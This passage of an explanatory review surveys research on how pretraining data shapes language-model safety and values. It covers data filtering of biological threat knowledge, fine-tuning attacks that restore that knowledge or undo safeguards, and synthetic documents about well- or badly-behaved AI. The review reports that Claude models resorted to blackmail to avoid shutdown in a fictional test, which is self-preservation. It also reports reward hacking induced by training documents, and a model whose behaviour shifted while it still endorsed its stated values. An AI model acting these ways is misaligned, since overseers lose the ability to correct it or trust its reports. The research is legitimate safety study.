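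These results raise a concern about quality classifiers, which also select text by a model's scores. Nobody has shown that a trait passes from Llama 3 to the models that train on FineWeb-Edu, and selecting pairs for one hidden instruction is far more targeted than keeping educational pages. But a curator can't rule out such a transfer by reading the selected pages, because each page may be ordinary on its own.

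For the purpose of dividing work, data of this kind are still separate from the model, because their effect persists when a different model is trained on them. A data team could discover the flattery by training almost any proxy model and testing it. The same precaution could fail with the owl numbers, because a proxy from another model family would learn nothing about owls, and the team would approve a dataset that changes the model it was meant for.

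## Do data decisions shape a model's values and safety?

The text that teaches a language model its skills may also affect its behavior. This could happen in at least three ways, apart from the hidden traits that a teacher model can pass to its student. First, a model trained on no text about a dangerous subject will be less able to help someone misuse it. Second, a corpus contains writing by many kinds of people, honest and dishonest, and a model learns to continue text in any of their voices. Third, a corpus contains news, research and science fiction about AI, from which a model may learn how people expect an AI assistant to behave.

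Developers try to control a model's behaviour mostly in post-training. They want an aligned model, one that acts as its developers and users intend. A misaligned model might deceive its users or sabotage an attempt to shut it down. If post-training could reliably produce good behaviour from any starting point, a data team could choose pretraining text for skill alone.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

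In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text related to biological threats keeps a model from learning about them. They trained transformers with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens from either an ordinary corpus or a filtered one.

Their filter first checks each document against a list of technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 91% of the total, stay in the corpus. The strict version deletes all the others. In a milder version, a classifier checks the flagged documents in the last phase of training and deletes only those it judges relevant to biological threats. The team replaced whatever the filter removed, so every model trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

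The filtered models did about as well as the others on general benchmarks but scored no better than chance on a demanding test of threat-related knowledge, in which they couldn't compare the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas post-training safeguards typically fail within a few hundred. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a network's internal processing of dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled it but taught the filtered models nothing dangerous.

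In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run many more. Good training text may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset they used for the attack, related datasets and test questions together cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering also doesn't help if someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model the summary of a relevant paper, it answered questions about the paper well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could make use of this weakness by leaving the knowledge out of the model and giving trusted users a database that contains it.

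*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering the pretraining data lowered the model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Its performance on harmless tasks did not drop significantly.

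This is weaker evidence, because the unfiltered model knew little to begin with and shortcuts can easily raise scores on such tests. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions from the same benchmark, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

Filters remove harmless text too. In the last phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter deleted every document flagged by a list of terms, which was 9.4% of the total. Their milder filter deleted only 5.0%, because a classifier cleared almost half of the flagged documents. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly reduced their models' knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. They also found it hard to tell in advance which classifier would work. The one that did best on artificial test documents made the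 filter worse when they added it as a second check. As with quality filters, someone also has to make a social judgement about what to exclude.

It isn't clear how well filtering will work in much larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, and becomes more effective as models grow. But the largest models tested had about 7 billion parameters, and the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

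### Teaching a model about harm

Bad attitudes may be harder to filter out than facts. The idea of training on human preferences during pretraining goes back to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). The paper's best method keeps undesirable text in the corpus. A second model scores the text by how well it fits human preferences, and the language model learns to predict text given its score. This reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by corrective fine-tuning.

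In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried a wider range of changes to the corpus in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and trained models on different selections. After pretraining, every model received safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

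| Pretraining text | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages, plus less safe pages rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus conversations that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons about why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest pages made the model more likely to comply with requests it was meant to refuse, perhaps because its training data contained no examples of them. Raffel worries that filtering can have hidden drawbacks like this one.

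The full method also puts a marker in harmful passages and, when the model is in use, steers it away from continuations likely to produce that marker. This lowered the rate to 8.4%, though some of the last improvement may come from how the model generates text rather than from the corpus.

Before any post-training, attacks succeeded 44% of the time on the model trained on ordinary text and 11% of the time on the one trained with the safety changes. After safety training, very few attacks succeeded on either model, which hid this difference. It reappeared after fine-tuning on mathematics, which nearly quadrupled the attack success rate for the model trained on ordinary text. A developer who tested the models only straight after safety training would have concluded that the corpus hardly mattered.

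Later tests by other groups were less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered versions of these models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the finished model refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice as many as their own models did. When they gave its base model their own post-training, the refusal rate fell to 17.3%, but more attacks succeeded.

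O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering might work for biology because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of the sources. It might fail for toxic behaviour because a willingness to insult people or help with a crime doesn't depend on any particular fact. This explanation is speculative, but it fits both sets of results.

### Text about AI

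If models learn from their training text how AI systems behave, text predicting that AI will behave badly could partly cause that behavior. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on an ordinary corpus, and another on the same corpus with most discussion of AI removed. Two more trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

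The researchers then described a situation to each model, such as designing its own successor, and offered it one aligned and one misaligned action. These are the shares of misaligned choices before post-training:

| Corpus | Questions based on articles | Questions based on a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
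| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The article questions are an easy test, because the team had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is better evidence, because the team generated no documents for those. Good examples had far more effect than bad ones, and more effect than removing discussion of AI.

After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action in 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on the bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Adding good examples lowered the average score on seven general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. Some individual scores fell more, with ARC-Easy dropping from 85% to 74% in the model that saw the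 documents throughout training.

Tice and colleagues used small models and lacked the resources to repeat the training runs. Choosing between two described actions is also much simpler than behaving well through a long task with real tools. Still, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, supports the general idea. Reward hacking means earning a high score without properly doing the task. The paper found that documents discussing Claude's tendency to do this, without demonstrating it, could raise or lower how often a model trained on them did it.

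### Does post-training override the effect?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Between pretraining and post-training, one version of the model received 340 million tokens of good examples, another received the same amount of bad examples, and a third received neither. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions still differed in the expected order, though by less. On a wider range of chat tests, good and bad examples mostly had similar effects, and both versions did at least as well as the one with neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the averages were indistinguishable.

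The post-training consisted of mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. Either this post-training removed most of the difference, or the documents never had much effect beyond situations like those they described. OpenAI suggests that reading about misbehaviour, whether or not the AI in the document resists it, makes the idea clearer to a model and so makes good behaviour easier to learn later. That could also explain why Tice and colleagues' bad examples seemed to help after post-training.

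In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) investigated why Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down in a fictional test. Safety training had consisted mostly of chat, and the researchers concluded that in other settings the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

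They then trained a model on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In their experiments, improvements from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

The two companies' results may differ because Anthropic's documents described Claude's character in detail, while OpenAI's described AI systems in general. The small amount of chat training that followed Anthropic's documents was meant to teach the format of conversation, not particular behaviour, so it probably doesn't explain the gain. Later training can matter in other cases, however. Minder and colleagues found that values from pretraining improved choices in moral dilemmas only if the post-training conversations expressed a matching character. A data team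 that wants to influence values may therefore need to know what the post-training team plans to teach.

Anthropic also tested whether more fine-tuning makes earlier training on documents redundant. It used 41 million tokens of documents about a model's specification, the written rules for how the model should behave, and between 1,250 and 80,000 fine-tuning examples. Combining the documents with fine-tuning worked better than fine-tuning alone for every number of examples tested.

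But a small number of contrary examples can undo the benefit. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models assign trading crews to voyages in an invented world. They first trained each model on 190 million tokens of documents about either a charter of fairness rules or the pursuit of profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, so only the documents indicated which motive to follow.

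The method worked at first in their largest model, with about 110 billion parameters. After training on the charter, the model followed it 90% of the time when the charter and profit favoured different crews. But when the researchers made 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, favour profit, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

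The charter documents did teach the model something that fine-tuning had left out. When the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules, the model followed the other two 53% of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 19% if it had not. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and expect that leading developers have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

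Post-training can also improve behaviour substantially without relying on documents from earlier training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour across dozens of benchmarks and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Kutasov and colleagues cut misbehaviour on a set of three tests from 22% to about 1% by training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advises people facing ethical dilemmas.

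In the second case, a small set of carefully written examples produced the new behaviour, with no change to the network's architecture. When post-training overrides the effects of pretraining, it often does so through another decision about data.

Pretraining text may have little influence on some failures. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly unsafe examples can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the pretraining mix had little effect on how widely this misbehaviour spread in a small artificial test environment. Tice and colleagues' good examples also failed to prevent it.

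### Early or late?

If text about values works just as well near the end of training, it can stay out of the main corpus and a separate team can add it later. Tice and colleagues found that it worked nearly as well in their models. After post-training, models that had seen good examples throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that had seen them only in a final 1 billion tokens.

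Minder and colleagues came to a different conclusion. They added first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, to about 10% of the documents in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. In each comment, an imagined assistant reflects on the document in light of written principles. The comments made up about 0.55% of the training text. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the comments throughout pretraining and another only near the end. Both then had the same post-training.

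The early model chose the risky action about 19 percentage points less often than the late one on moral dilemmas that the comments had not targeted. The late comments worked at least as well as the early ones against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

The early model also kept some of the principles it had learned in pretraining when post-training left them out. Minder and colleagues removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular principle, then asked questions that would normally lead the model to cite it. On average, the early model still cited the missing principle at 21% of its usual rate. A model that hadn't seen the comments in pretraining never cited the missing principles.

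Later training on chemistry lessons weakened the values of all the models, but the early ones kept their lead. It also raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in some of the earlier safety data, equal to 5% of the new examples, reversed most of the damage.

Small experiments may underestimate these effects. When Minder and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, the early model's advantage on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. Two scales are too few to establish a trend, and both model size and corpus size increased between them, but the result is a reason not to assume that the benefit will disappear in larger models.

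The result also depended on the training procedure. When Minder and colleagues trained the smaller models to predict only the comments, with the harmful documents shown as context, the models followed the written principles little better than models trained without comments. Which tokens count towards the loss is a training setting, so a data team that handed over only the text would leave an important choice to someone else.

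The early model may have done better partly because it learned to predict the documents and comments together, whereas the late model learned to predict the documents first and the comments much later.

### Would a different architecture change a model's values?

Controlled evidence on this is scarce. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares released models and finds that the safest of the leading ones use mixture-of-experts designs, but concludes that the effect of these designs is still unclear. The models also differ in their data and post-training.

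*Safe Transformer* (2026) tests a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and an added safety signal that people can inspect and control. On one set of harmful requests, attacks on this model succeeded 6.4% of the time on average, compared with 10.1% for the same base model with ordinary fine-tuning. The new design did worse against one of the four types of attack, which succeeded 20.4% of the time, compared with 5.8% for the ordinary model. Both models learned from the same helpful answers, but the rest of their training was not fully matched, so data could account for some of the difference.

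Better comparisons are possible. Waleffe and colleagues trained a transformer and a hybrid on the same data, and Merrill and colleagues nearly did so with Olmo Hybrid, but both teams focused on ability. Researchers could start by giving such pairs the same post-training and then the same safety tests. Until someone does this, the lack of evidence is no reason to think that architecture has no effect.

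Architecture could plausibly affect safety through recall. A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information from its prompt, but a recurrent network with a small state might retain less of a long document. It could also lose safety instructions from the start of a long conversation for the same reason.

Some safety methods change the data and the network together. In July 2026, Anthropic described modular pretraining, which confines dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses) to particular modules that developers can switch on or off. Developers have to decide which knowledge to confine and design a network that can keep it separate, so the data and model teams would have to plan together.

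### What developers disclose

Developers often publish a report, called a system card or model card, with a new model, but these reports may include little detail about pretraining filters. In the card for its 2025 open-weight model, OpenAI wrote that it "filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training", especially hazardous biological knowledge, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). OpenAI has also hinted at some filtering for GPT-4o.

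O'Brien and colleagues looked at public statements by several leading developers in 2025. None of the statements gave precise details of what the developer had removed from its training data, how much it had removed, how it had done so, or how it had checked the result. Stella Biderman, who worked on the project, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" and attributed this to competition and worries about copyright.

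Companies' research posts can be more informative. Chen and colleagues describe their classifiers, threshold and results, but they present the filter as an experiment, not as part of how a particular Claude model was trained. Kutasov and colleagues describe Anthropic's actual practice at a later stage of training, and list documents about the constitution among the methods the company uses to align Claude.

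Developers have good reasons to keep some of this private. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the text they had filtered out, because a ready-made collection of it could help someone restore the missing knowledge. A developer could still publish how much text it removed and how the model performed with and without the filter.
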